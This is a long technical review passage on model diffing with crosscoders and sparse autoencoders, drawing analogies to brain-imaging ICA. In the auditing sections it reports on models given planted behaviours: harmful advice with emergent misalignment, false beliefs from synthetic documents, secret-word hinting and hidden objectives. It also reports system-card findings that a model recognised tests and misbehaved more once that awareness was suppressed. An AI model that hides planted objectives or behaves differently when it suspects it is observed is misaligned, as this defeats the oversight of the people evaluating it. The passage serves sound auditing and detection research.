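A fixed template also limits what researchers can find. A network that occurs only in patients, or that appeared in just one of the two original datasets, is not among the 53. The analysis still returns 53 networks without reporting that one is missing, and the extra activity ends up in the remainder or distorts the maps of other networks. NeuroMark's developers checked that connectivity between the 53 networks distinguishes patients with several disorders from healthy people, so the template captures some effects of illness,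 but it may miss others. Duda and colleagues list the use of a single template, built only from healthy controls, as a limitation and suggest making others for particular diagnoses.

Template ICA and related Bayesian methods use a less rigid template, which records both the average map and how much people usually vary at each voxel. *Individual patterns of functional connectivity in neonates* describes how to build one for newborns. The researchers ran group ICA on 24 babies, then split each of 35 babies' scans in half and applied dual regression to both halves. They used differences between the halves of each scan to estimate noise, and attributed the remaining variation to real differences between babies. *Tracking functional brain networks in preterm and term infants using precision mapping* used the same kind of method, also with a template from infants, and obtained a standard deviation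 as well as a best estimate for every map. The standard deviations show where a scan was too weak to move the estimate away from the template.

Population data can also correct a template. *Bayesian brain mapping* started from an atlas whose networks cannot overlap and estimated how strongly people in a large sample engaged each network at each location. It found that one part of the default mode network, which the atlas places in only the right temporal lobe, involves both sides. This method can correct for deviations from the atlas that many people share, but a feature that only one person has may still be pulled towards the average, as in PROFUMO.

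### What to check in an attached model's residual

A language model attached to an existing dictionary is like a new patient whose brain scan is analyzed with a fixed template. The dictionary's features and labels come from the models it was trained on, so they can describe only what the new model shares with those models. Anything else ends up in the residual (the difference between the model's activations and their reconstruction) or in features that already have another meaning.

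The size of the residual is a poor guide to whether the dictionary has missed something important. Suppose a hidden behaviour is active on one token in a thousand and adds a vector whose squared length is a tenth of the average variance per token. If the dictionary misses it completely, the explained variance falls by 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The differences between Ognev and colleagues' three seeds were up to thirty times as large. A dictionary can therefore miss an important behaviour even when the share is 1.01.

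An auditor should look for structure in the residual instead. Because a language model's activations contain almost no noise, a recurring pattern in the residual is something the model computed and the dictionary did not represent. One way to find such patterns is to train a small SAE on the residual and read the text where each of its features is active, especially for features that are active in a narrow range of contexts. The method in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* includes a separate channel for the residual. When the researchers planted three hidden objectives in each of two held-out models, the top-ranked residual feature corresponded to the planted objective in all six cases.

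Not every such pattern is new, because the dictionary also misses some structure in the models it was trained on. Attaching an ordinary model of the same kind, ideally the previous version, would show how much missed structure to expect. Both models should be run on text where a difference between them would matter, including conversations with their template tokens.

Some new concepts leave no residual. If a concept's activation is always proportional to an existing feature's, the new decoder can add the concept's direction to that feature's direction. The reconstruction is then perfect, but the feature's old label is incomplete. The new encoder can also reuse a feature that the original models rarely use. More than half of SharedSAE's features are this rare, with no original model selecting them on more than 0.1 percent of tokens. The auditor can look for reuse by comparing where each feature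 is active in the new model and in the old ones. To detect a changed direction, they can compare decoders if the new model is a fine-tuned version of an old one. Otherwise, they can steer with the feature and check whether its effects have changed.

### Training together or matching afterwards

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue for training separate dictionaries and matching them afterwards. They study models such as CLIP, which represent images and captions in a common space. A concept's image and text directions often differ in these models, although ideally they would be the same. For 65 kinds of object, the average cosine between the two directions was only about 0.49.

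A single SAE for images and text has one decoder direction per feature, so it must either give the concept two features or find a compromise. If the two directions have length 1 and a cosine of $\rho$, the best compromise lies halfway between them and loses a share of

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of the concept's squared strength in each. With a cosine of 0.5, this is a quarter. Lee and colleagues prove that adding a penalty to encourage common features causes exactly this loss once the penalty is strong enough, in a simplified case with one concept.

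Their alternative is to train one SAE on images and another on text, then use the Hungarian algorithm to pair features that are active on the same image and caption. Given an image, this method ranked the correct caption first 16.0 percent of the time, compared with 6.1 percent for a shared SAE with the same total number of parameters and 7.1 percent for the better of two versions with a penalty. Its reconstruction error was almost the same as the plain shared SAE's (0.089 against 0.090), so on real data the benefit was mostly in the matching. In simulations where the image and text directions were identical, the shared SAE had the lower error.

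This result does not contradict SharedSAE's, because SharedSAE and crosscoders have a separate decoder for each model and so don't need a compromise direction. The objection applies, however, to designs that force one direction on every model, such as the designated shared features in some crosscoders, or a single SAE for models that adapters have translated into a common space.

With separate decoders, the choice depends more on what the dictionary is for. Matching separate SAEs after training gave a median correlation of 0.43 between language models, too low to rely on one set of labels. Joint training did much better, and it doesn't necessarily make individual concepts harder to find. When Ognev and colleagues planted 512 known concepts in three simulated models, the shared dictionary recovered them better than separate SAEs did, especially in the smallest model. But the test seems to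 have used concepts that the models share, where pooling data should help.

Separate dictionaries are better for concepts that only one model has, because a feature doesn't have to be useful to other models to be included. An auditor could therefore use the shared dictionary for its labels and also train a few SAEs on the new model alone. A feature that recurs in several of these SAEs, but whose activity can't be predicted from any combination of shared features, would be a good candidate for a new concept.

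## Following features across layers and training checkpoints

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder partly to compare the layers of a single network. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector for every token, called the residual stream, so an axis means roughly the same thing from one layer to the next. The tokens correspond as well. Researchers can therefore stack the layers' activations either way:

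$$\begin{pmatrix} H_1 \\ \vdots \\ H_L \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} F_1 \\ \vdots \\ F_L \end{pmatrix} D \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} H_1 & \cdots & H_L \end{pmatrix} \approx F \begin{pmatrix} D_1 & \cdots & D_L \end{pmatrix}$$

The layout on the left corresponds to group ICA's shared maps, so a feature has the same direction at every layer. The crosscoder, on the right, corresponds to shared time courses, so a feature's direction can change from layer to layer. The same choice arises for checkpoints saved during training, where it affects when a feature seems to appear.

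### One direction at every layer

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted one dictionary to the outputs of all 12 layers of BERT, an early language model. To find where a feature emerges, they averaged its 1,000 largest strengths at each layer. For one feature that responded to the word "left", the strongest examples mixed several meanings at layer 0, but by layer 4 they all meant "departed". At that layer, the feature's strength alone identified the verb about as accurately as a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. A feature for runs of adjectives developed more slowly, between layers 4 and 8. The averages changed fairly smoothly across layers, which Yun and colleagues took as a sign that features persist through later layers with gradually declining weight.

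In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on all layers of each model they studied, mostly models from the Pythia family. Across 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but for any one token, a feature was usually active at only one. A feature's variance over layers for a single token was between 1 and 10 percent of its variance over all tokens. A smooth curve like those for BERT could therefore be an average over tokens on which the feature is active at different layers.

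The information may be that short-lived, or it may continue in a different direction that another dictionary entry represents. To test this, Lawson and colleagues used a "tuned lens", a set of linear maps that translate every layer into the coordinates of the last one. Features then stayed active over somewhat more layers for a given token, but the overall pattern was similar. This test is not conclusive, because the maps are trained to predict the model's output from each layer and may not align every feature.

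### A direction that drifts

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They normalised each layer's activations so that every layer counted about equally. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss because it did not need a new copy of a feature for every layer. But training a crosscoder takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs that each have as many features as the whole crosscoder, and in the larger training runs it needed about twice as much compute as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

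Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, even where the feature stayed strong. Some features lasted through the whole model while their directions changed rapidly.

Drift like this can mislead a single dictionary. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 at four layers and its direction turns by 30 degrees at each step:

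| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength along the layer 1 direction | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Decoder norm in a crosscoder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one fixed direction, the concept seems to fade and vanish. The crosscoder correctly shows it at full strength throughout.

The crosscoder has the opposite weakness because it uses one code for all layers. Suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens, but the concept is represented at layer 2 on only 50 of them. The best-fitting decoder norm at layer 2 is then 0.5, the same as if the concept were present at half strength on all 100. Lawson and colleagues' results suggest that such differences between tokens are common. They had started with a design much like a crosscoder, but dropped it partly because a single code cannot show a feature's activity changing from layer to layer.

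### Features during pre-training

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, with all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from then until the end at step 143,000. They dated features by decoder norm because they reasoned that the sparsity penalty pushes the norm towards zero at checkpoints where a feature is absent.

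Some features existed in the randomly initialised model and faded during training. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen before, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits earlier findings that induction depends on previous-token information. More complex features also tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31.

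The model clearly changes early in training. Before the features form, its predictions come close to the frequencies of single words and word pairs, a result that does not depend on the crosscoder. Ge and colleagues also report that around step 1,000 most features change to a direction nearly perpendicular to their earlier one. This is weaker evidence, because a feature that has not formed yet has a short decoder vector, whose direction may mean very little. Their design leaves absent features with small norms instead of exact zeros, so their directions can still be measured.

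To test whether features had a causal effect, Ge and colleagues removed those that contributed most to three tasks: subject-verb agreement, induction, and identifying who receives an object. Removing a few dozen disrupted performance. Keeping only the top features restored it on the first two tasks but not on the third. Several features for the phrase between subject and verb were each the most important at different points in training, so the model seems to have replaced parts of its method as it learned.

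In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used only two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen where accuracy or activations changed sharply. For Pythia-1B, they chose the checkpoints after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. They also studied two other models of similar size, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM.

Instead of decoder norms, they compared how much a feature matters to a task. If $E_c$ is the estimated effect of switching the feature off at checkpoint $c$, the share of the later checkpoint is

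$$\frac{|E_2|}{|E_1| + |E_2|}$$

This measure shows when a model starts using a feature, which may be later than when the feature first forms. In Pythia, early features tended to respond to particular word endings or to single words such as "woman". Later features responded to grammatical categories such as prepositions, and new features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, some features for one language were replaced by features for several languages.

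Bayazit and colleagues then switched off ten important features per task, one at a time, and measured the actual effects. In Pythia, the relative effects at the two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with their measure and 0.79 with relative decoder norms. The correlation with decoder norms was lowest for the earliest pair of checkpoints, at 0.71, and was only 0.32 on one task. Each correlation used only ten features, and choosing them by estimated effect may have favoured their measure. Still, a large decoder norm evidently doesn't prove that the model relies on the feature.

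Researchers can also use decoder vectors to separate fading from rotation. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) trained a vision model on five tasks in a row and used crosscoders to study why it forgot the earlier ones. They rebuilt each task's classifier from the current directions of its original features. If rotation alone were responsible, this should have restored accuracy, but it did so only for the first task and helped the others very little. They conclude that fading was the main cause, though they have not tested how much the result varies between crosscoders.

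### Distillation without new features

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared a small reasoning model before and after on-policy distillation. In this method, the small model is the student, which writes its own answers, and a teacher model scores every token. For each of three teachers, they trained one crosscoder on the student before distillation, the student after distillation and the teacher.

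They first had to find out which features each student was using, which the joint code cannot show. The obvious solution is to give the encoder one student's activations and leave the other student's input empty. This fails when the two are very similar. If $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the encoder weights for the old and new student, their contribution to the features' scores is

$$W_0 h_0 + W_1 h_1 = (W_0 + W_1)\,\frac{h_0 + h_1}{2} + \frac{W_0 - W_1}{2}\,(h_0 - h_1)$$

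The activations $h_0$ and $h_1$ differed by only 7 to 12 percent, so the last term was tiny and changing $W_0 - W_1$ barely affected the training loss. Much of $W_0 - W_1$ was still left over from the random initialisation. Yu and colleagues therefore put the same student's activations into both inputs, which makes the last term zero. The problem should affect any crosscoder trained on neighbouring checkpoints.

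With this method, the activation frequency of at least 98 percent of frequently used features changed by less than 20 percent. With the teacher that changed the student most, some of the largest changes were in features for words at which the model decides how to continue. A feature for "Wait" was active 35 percent less often after distillation, which brought it close to its rate in the teacher. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation adjusts how the model uses its existing features and doesn't add new ones.

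They also tested whether such adjustments affect performance. Distillation worked better when they first trained the student on some of the teacher's answers. Adding the resulting feature changes to a student without this preparation raised its accuracy from 18.6 to 21.3 percent, and removing them from a prepared student lowered it from 21.9 to 19.2 percent. Shuffling the changes among the features produced neither effect. This is good evidence that the adjustments affect performance, although the confidence intervals are wide.

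The claim that distillation adds no features is harder to establish. The crosscoders behind it use BatchTopK, which missed the effects of medical training in Minder and colleagues' comparison. They also left nearly a fifth of the variance in the student models' activations unexplained, and a new feature could account for some of that variance.

### What can move an emergence date

The L1 penalty shrinks decoder norms by a fixed amount, so it delays the apparent start of a feature that grows slowly. Suppose a feature's true strength rises from 0.1 to 1 in equal steps over ten checkpoints. With the shrinkage formula from the comparison of base and chat models, the dates are:

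| Penalty $\lambda$ | First checkpoint with a norm above zero | First checkpoint with 30 percent of the final norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 |

The strongest penalty doubles the date in the last column and makes steady growth look like a sudden start. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strong activations, which should distort the peaks less, but it still suppresses weak features.

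The same feature can also be correctly described as growing or shrinking during training, depending on whether activations are normalised. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to activations of typical length 10 early in training, and one of length 2 to activations of typical length 40 later. Without normalisation, the feature's strength doubles. If the researcher divides each checkpoint's activations by their typical length, it halves.

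The choice of checkpoints also affects which features the crosscoder learns, because features compete for dictionary entries and training favours those that reduce the error at more checkpoints. Ge and colleagues used 32 checkpoints, 21 of them from step 1,000 onward, so a feature that lasts from step 1,000 to the end has an advantage over one that exists at only two checkpoints. This may partly explain why most of the features they found persisted for over 60 percent of the checkpoints.

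Ge and colleagues found three features for long repeated passages, each present during a different period of training. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one such feature, but larger dictionaries split the concept's history among more features. Someone who looked only at the last feature would date the concept far too late. Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to features that are active often.

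Bayazit and colleagues' published labels allow a rough check, because they analysed the same Pythia checkpoints in pairs and as a set of three. The table shows where features with similar descriptions had most of their effect:

| Description | 1B and 4B tokens | 4B and 286B tokens | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns in HTML or code | 4B | 286B | – |
| First names | 4B | 286B | 286B |
| Newlines | 4B | 286B | 286B for two features, 1B and 286B for another |

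In the first pair, all three kinds of feature seem to have been in use by 4 billion tokens, but in the second pair they look new at 286 billion. The model may have replaced an early feature with a better one with nearly the same description, or the crosscoders may have divided the same activity differently. The labels aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but correlating the features' strengths on the same text would help.

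### Separating real changes from effects of the fit

Comparing two nearly identical checkpoints shows how much feature turnover to expect when a model has barely changed. Yu and colleagues' study comes close to this comparison. One of their teachers moved the student's predictions only a tenth as far as the most influential teacher did, yet 8 percent of the active features on an average token differed before and after training. With the most influential teacher, 12 percent differed, so perhaps only a third of that turnover reflects the larger change in the model. The third teacher also gave 8 percent, although it raised the student's accuracy by about eight points, compared with two for the first. The overall amount of turnover is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

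Refitting the crosscoder without a checkpoint can test the date assigned to a feature's first appearance. If a feature first appears at step 1,000 and the next checkpoint is at step 2,000, a crosscoder trained without the step 1,000 checkpoint should place it at step 2,000. If the date moves to step 10,000 or the feature disappears, the original date probably depended on the fit. Researchers would need to compare this with refits that change only the random seed, since that alone can make features disappear. They could also vary the penalty and the normalisation, and report a range of dates.

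A test that takes less compute is to keep the code from the remaining checkpoints and fit only a decoder for the omitted one, as in the second step of dual regression. If the feature develops gradually, its norm at the omitted checkpoint should lie between its norms at the neighbouring checkpoints.

As a check on individual checkpoints, Ge and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from one checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The probes' errors fell as decoder norms rose, with an average correlation of −0.87, so the norms track how easily one can read the feature from the activations. But the training labels came from the crosscoder's joint code, which depends partly on later checkpoints. Labels taken from the text itself, such as whether a noun is plural, would avoid this dependence and help to distinguish a concept that is weak on every token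 from one that the model has so far learned to recognise on only some tokens.

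## Finding planted behaviours: shared dictionaries as an audit tool

When a crosscoder labels a feature as new in a chat model, researchers usually have no known answer to check the label against. They can create one by training a model to do something specific, then test whether a shared dictionary reveals it. The sleeper agent was one such test, but its behaviour was very conspicuous. More recent tests plant subtler changes, and a crosscoder built for the purpose has found them reliably. But these tests provide little evidence about false alarms because they hardly ever include a fine-tuned model with no planted behaviour.

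### Why a small change is easy to miss

Narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one subject or habit, can change its behaviour a lot while changing its activations very little. As with the hidden behaviour discussed earlier, representing a vector of squared length 0.1 that appears on one token in a thousand reduces a crosscoder's error by only 0.0001 per token. Representing an ordinary feature that appears on one token in a hundred, with a squared length of 0.05 in each model, reduces the error by 0.001 per token. If the crosscoder has room for only one, it will learn the ordinary feature.

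The planted behaviour is easier to see in the difference between the two models' activations, because whatever they have in common cancels. Suppose each model's activations have a variance of 1 per token, and the planted behaviour contributes 0.0001 to the squared difference while the other effects of fine-tuning contribute 0.0009. The planted behaviour makes up 0.005 percent of the combined variance but 10 percent of the squared difference.

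### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, built a crosscoder around this difference. It works in four steps:

1. **Collect revealing text.** The base model answers 100,000 randomly chosen prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000. Both models then read all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers should contain more of its new habits than ordinary text does.
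2. **Divide the dictionary.** A fifth of the features are designated as shared and the rest as non-shared. Each set has its own limit on active features, so the shared set cannot take every place.
3. **Predict the difference.** An extra term in the loss rewards the non-shared features for reproducing the difference between the models.
4. **Rank the features.** The researchers examine the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative decoder norms.

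If $N$ is the non-shared set, the extra term is

$$L_\Delta = \Big\| h^{\text{ft}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j(x)\,\big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big) \Big\|^2$$

Non-shared features keep a decoder direction for each model, unlike the reserved features of a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. The relative norms of these directions can still provide evidence of a difference between the models.

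It is unclear which step contributes most to the method's results. The extra term has a weight of only 0.005. If a behaviour exists in one model and representing it reduces the reconstruction error by $g$, the extra term raises the total reward to $1.005g$, assuming both errors are on the same scale. The reward for a shared feature of the same size is still $2g$. The separate limits and the text pairs may therefore matter more than the loss that gives the method its name. Kassem and colleagues varied the training data and the size of the dictionary, but did not report removing these components one at a time.

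### Ten models with a known change

The method was tested on ten fine-tuned models. Six had learned to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. This training also made them behave badly on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Two had learned a false claim from synthetic documents, either that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban or that cakes need a much hotter oven than they do. One gave hints about the secret word "gold" without saying it. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

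The baselines were a crosscoder with designated shared features and two BatchTopK crosscoders, one with 200 active features per token and the other with 400. A method succeeded if it produced a feature whose steering effects and most-activating texts matched the planted change.

| Planted change | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
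| Harmful advice, three Qwen models | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice, three Llama models | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word, Gemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats, Qwen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kansas vote, Llama | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake baking, Llama | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

(Kassem and colleagues name five successes for BatchTopK with 200 active features, but count four elsewhere.)

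All the baselines found harmful advice in Qwen and missed it in Llama, so success depended on the model as well as the behaviour. Reconstruction quality did not indicate which methods would fail. On the Llama models, BatchTopK with 400 active features missed all three changes, although it explained 81.6 percent of the variance, slightly more than Delta-Crosscoder's 80.1 to 80.5 percent.

The original base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed with the claim when the researchers steered it by adding the cake feature's direction. The cat preference was much harder to identify. Steering the base model with the cat feature mostly produced more talk about animals in general, though the texts that most activated the feature did contain cats and number sequences like those from the fine-tuning.

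Ten successes out of ten leave the true success rate uncertain. A method that succeeds 74 percent of the time would still get this result about one time in twenty. Delta-Crosscoder beat designated shared features on four models and never did worse. If the two methods were equally likely to win on each of those four models, Delta-Crosscoder would win all four one time in 16. Three of the four are the same Llama model with different kinds of harmful advice, so the results are hardly independent.

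Kassem and colleagues report no false positives at the level of the method, but they define a false positive as a model for which the method finds nothing useful, which is normally called a miss. They also report that, in most cases, only the top feature of the three affected the planted behaviour. An auditor can easily check three features, so this is a minor problem when there is a planted behaviour to find. These results don't show what the top three features would look like after harmless training.

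The closest test of this compared two identical copies of Llama. The relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature had a convincing effect. But identical copies have no difference to represent, whereas any fine-tuning creates one. The margin may also be narrow. In a run without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme feature had a relative norm reported as 52.5, presumably a percentage. One of its decoder directions would then be about 11 percent longer than the other, compared with 2 percent for the identical copies. A harmless fine-tune could plausibly produce a difference between these two or larger than both.

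By default, the crosscoder's training text included the model's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would rarely have. Leaving out that data made little difference in the two settings Kassem and colleagues checked, emergent misalignment and the Kansas vote.

### Simpler ways to find the difference

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) needs no dictionary. It translates differences in activations into words, which an AI agent uses to guess at the fine-tuning. The agent then questions the model to refine its guess. For Delta-Crosscoder, a language model had to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning from nothing but two steered answers and the texts that most activated the feature.

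On a five-point scale, the two methods scored about the same for harmful advice and false facts, and both got full marks for the secret word. ADL did better on the cat preference. Kassem and colleagues used ADL's best published score for each task instead of running it under the same conditions, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that a dictionary is not always needed to find a narrow change. The advantage of a dictionary is that it gives the auditor a feature to inspect and steer.

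### Comparing six alignment methods

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, studied changes with a known cause but no planted behaviour. They used six algorithms to train three models of three to four billion parameters on an AI model's ratings of answers, and compared each trained model with its original. They measured how easily a linear probe could tell preferred answers from rejected ones, and used a crosscoder to sort features by the length and angle of their two decoder directions.

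Two of the algorithms, KTO and GRPO, made preferences easier to read from the activations. On Llama, the probe's accuracy rose from 84 percent to 96 percent with KTO and to 95 percent with GRPO. PPO and SimPO changed it by less than half a point, while DPO lowered it to 80 percent and ORPO to 79 percent. Using the crosscoders, Sinha and colleagues attribute DPO's decline to the rotation of shared features and ORPO's to their weakening.

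The crosscoder evidence for this is weak. Between 94 and 97 percent of the features were dead by the end of training. The cutoffs for sorting the rest varied from run to run, and in nearly every run a relative norm just above 0.5 was enough to call a feature specific to the aligned model, although 0.5 normally means that the two models share the feature equally. The researchers also chose the layers separately for each algorithm, so they compared layers 10 to 12 of Llama after PPO with layers 24 to 26 after ORPO.

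ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, KTO and SimPO, and it badly damaged Llama, whose score on a standard conversation test fell from 6.33 to 2.12. The features could have weakened because of that damage rather than because of the algorithm itself. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they did no causal tests. Their PPO and SimPO models, which barely changed on the probe, would make useful controls for a study of this kind.

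### Model diffing in system cards

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Anthropic also used model diffing before releasing the model. Researchers trained one SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training and checked that it reconstructed other snapshots equally well. They then measured which features became more active between an early snapshot and the final model. This treats the snapshots like brains registered to one template. The feature directions stay fixed and only their strengths can differ, so the comparison would miss a concept that the SAE had not learned.

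Features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among those that increased most on tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. In one set of tests, the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone, so the model's remarks about being tested could not explain the increase. The features changed little on ordinary documents.

To see whether this awareness affected behaviour, they suppressed related directions while the model responded to 100 tempting scenarios. Without suppression, the model never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the directions raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8 or 9 percent, while suppressing ten random features at the same strength left it at zero. The effect was smaller on a second set of scenarios and absent on a third.

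The suppressed directions included simple differences between activations on two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". In longer simulated conversations, suppressing either this difference or the SAE feature for fake content increased several kinds of bad behaviour. Subtracting activations can therefore work as well as using a dictionary, but only once the researcher knows what to look for, and the SAE comparison drew attention to several of the relevant concepts.

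Anthropic also used logit diff amplification, which ignores activations and exaggerates the difference between two models' predictions. If $\ell$ stands for the scores that determine the probability of each next token, the amplified scores are

$$\ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and training has raised the probability of one from 0.1 to 1 percent. Amplifying this change with $\alpha = 1$ raises the probability to about 9 percent, so a rare change is easier to notice. Amplification made Claude Sonnet 4.5 say earlier and more often that it was being tested.

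For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic inspected the ten SAE features that increased most between checkpoints. Storytelling features rose on several misbehaviour tests, possibly because the model increasingly treated the scenarios as fiction. Anthropic describes the significance as unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also has a section on white-box model diffing.

### Counting models instead of tokens

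All these comparisons use a great deal of text but very few models. In brain imaging, dual regression gives each subject one map per network, and researchers then test these maps for differences between groups, as Nickerson and colleagues describe. In a permutation test, which is often used for this, researchers measure the difference between patients and healthy people, shuffle the group labels many times and count how often a shuffled difference is at least as large. If the illness has no effect, the labels are interchangeable.

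With 20 people in one group and 19 in the other, there are about 69 billion ways to assign the labels. With one model in each group, there are only two ways, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/2.

More tokens do not solve this. Suppose a feature's average strength varies between comparable models with variance $\sigma_B^2$, and from token to token with variance $\sigma_W^2$. If we measure two independently trained models on $n$ independent tokens each, the difference between their averages has variance

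$$2\Big(\sigma_B^2 + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{n}\Big)$$

With $\sigma_B^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_W^2 = 100$, the variance is 4 for 100 tokens and 2.0002 for a million. The remaining variance comes from ordinary differences between models, which more tokens do not reduce. Similarly, scanning one patient for a hundred hours would not show how much healthy people differ.

An auditor may care only about these two models, and with enough text of one kind can establish that they differ on it. But almost any training changes a model, so to judge whether a difference is suspicious, the auditor needs to know what changes harmless training would have made.

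One way to find out is to fine-tune the base model several times on harmless data. Suppose a crosscoder flags 20 features in the audited model, and the same procedure flags 12, 14, 15, 17 and 18 in five harmless fine-tunes. The audited model ranks first out of six. If it were just another harmless fine-tune, it would do so one time in six, which gives a one-sided p-value of

$$\frac{1 + 0}{1 + 5} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.17$$

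With five harmless fine-tunes as reference models, a rank test cannot give a p-value below 1/6, even if the audited model has 2,000 flagged features. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reference models. Assuming that the counts of flagged features are normally distributed would lower the p-value for 20 features to 0.07, but five counts are too few to check that assumption.

The harmless fine-tunes average about 15 flagged features, so most of the 20 features flagged here may be ordinary side effects of training, but the auditor can't tell which ones from the count alone. Testing every feature separately would also produce many false positives. In a dictionary of 20,000 features, over 3,000 would rank first out of six by chance. The auditor could instead compare only the most extreme feature from each model. Brain-imaging researchers do the same when they test thousands of voxels at once, recording the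 largest value in the whole map after each shuffle.

The reference models must match the audited one in the amount of data, the learning rate, the training method and everything else except the suspected behaviour. Otherwise the audited model could stand out just because it was trained for longer. An outside auditor may not know these details, and repeating a developer's full post-training 19 times would be very expensive. Small fine-tunes like those in Kassem and colleagues' tests are a more realistic place to start.

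### What each control can rule out

Harmless fine-tunes do not replace other controls, because each addresses a different explanation for a flagged feature:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Retraining the crosscoder with new seeds | The feature depends on the dictionary's random starting point |
| Harmless fine-tunes | Any similar training would change this feature |
| Held-out text | The feature stood out by chance on the text used to select it |
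| Steering with random directions | Any equally strong disturbance would change the behaviour |

New seeds do not add models to the comparison. A feature that appears with every seed is a repeatable finding about these two models, but it may still be a normal result of fine-tuning.

Auditors need held-out text because they look at the features that changed most, and those changes may be measurement error. If 10,000 features have not changed and measurement error is normally distributed, the largest apparent change will be nearly four standard deviations from zero. On new text, that feature's expected change is zero. The new text should also cover different subjects, since a feature may have changed in only one context.

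Steering can show that a feature affects behaviour, which brain-imaging researchers can rarely show for a component. The result depends on which model is steered. When Kassem and colleagues added the emergent misalignment direction to the base model, it began to give harmful answers. This shows that the direction can cause the behaviour and that the base model already had the capacity for it, so fine-tuning may have made an existing feature easier to activate. Testing whether the fine-tuned model relies on the feature requires suppressing it in that model. Doing so reduced the harmful answers, but had a weaker effect than adding the direction to the base model.
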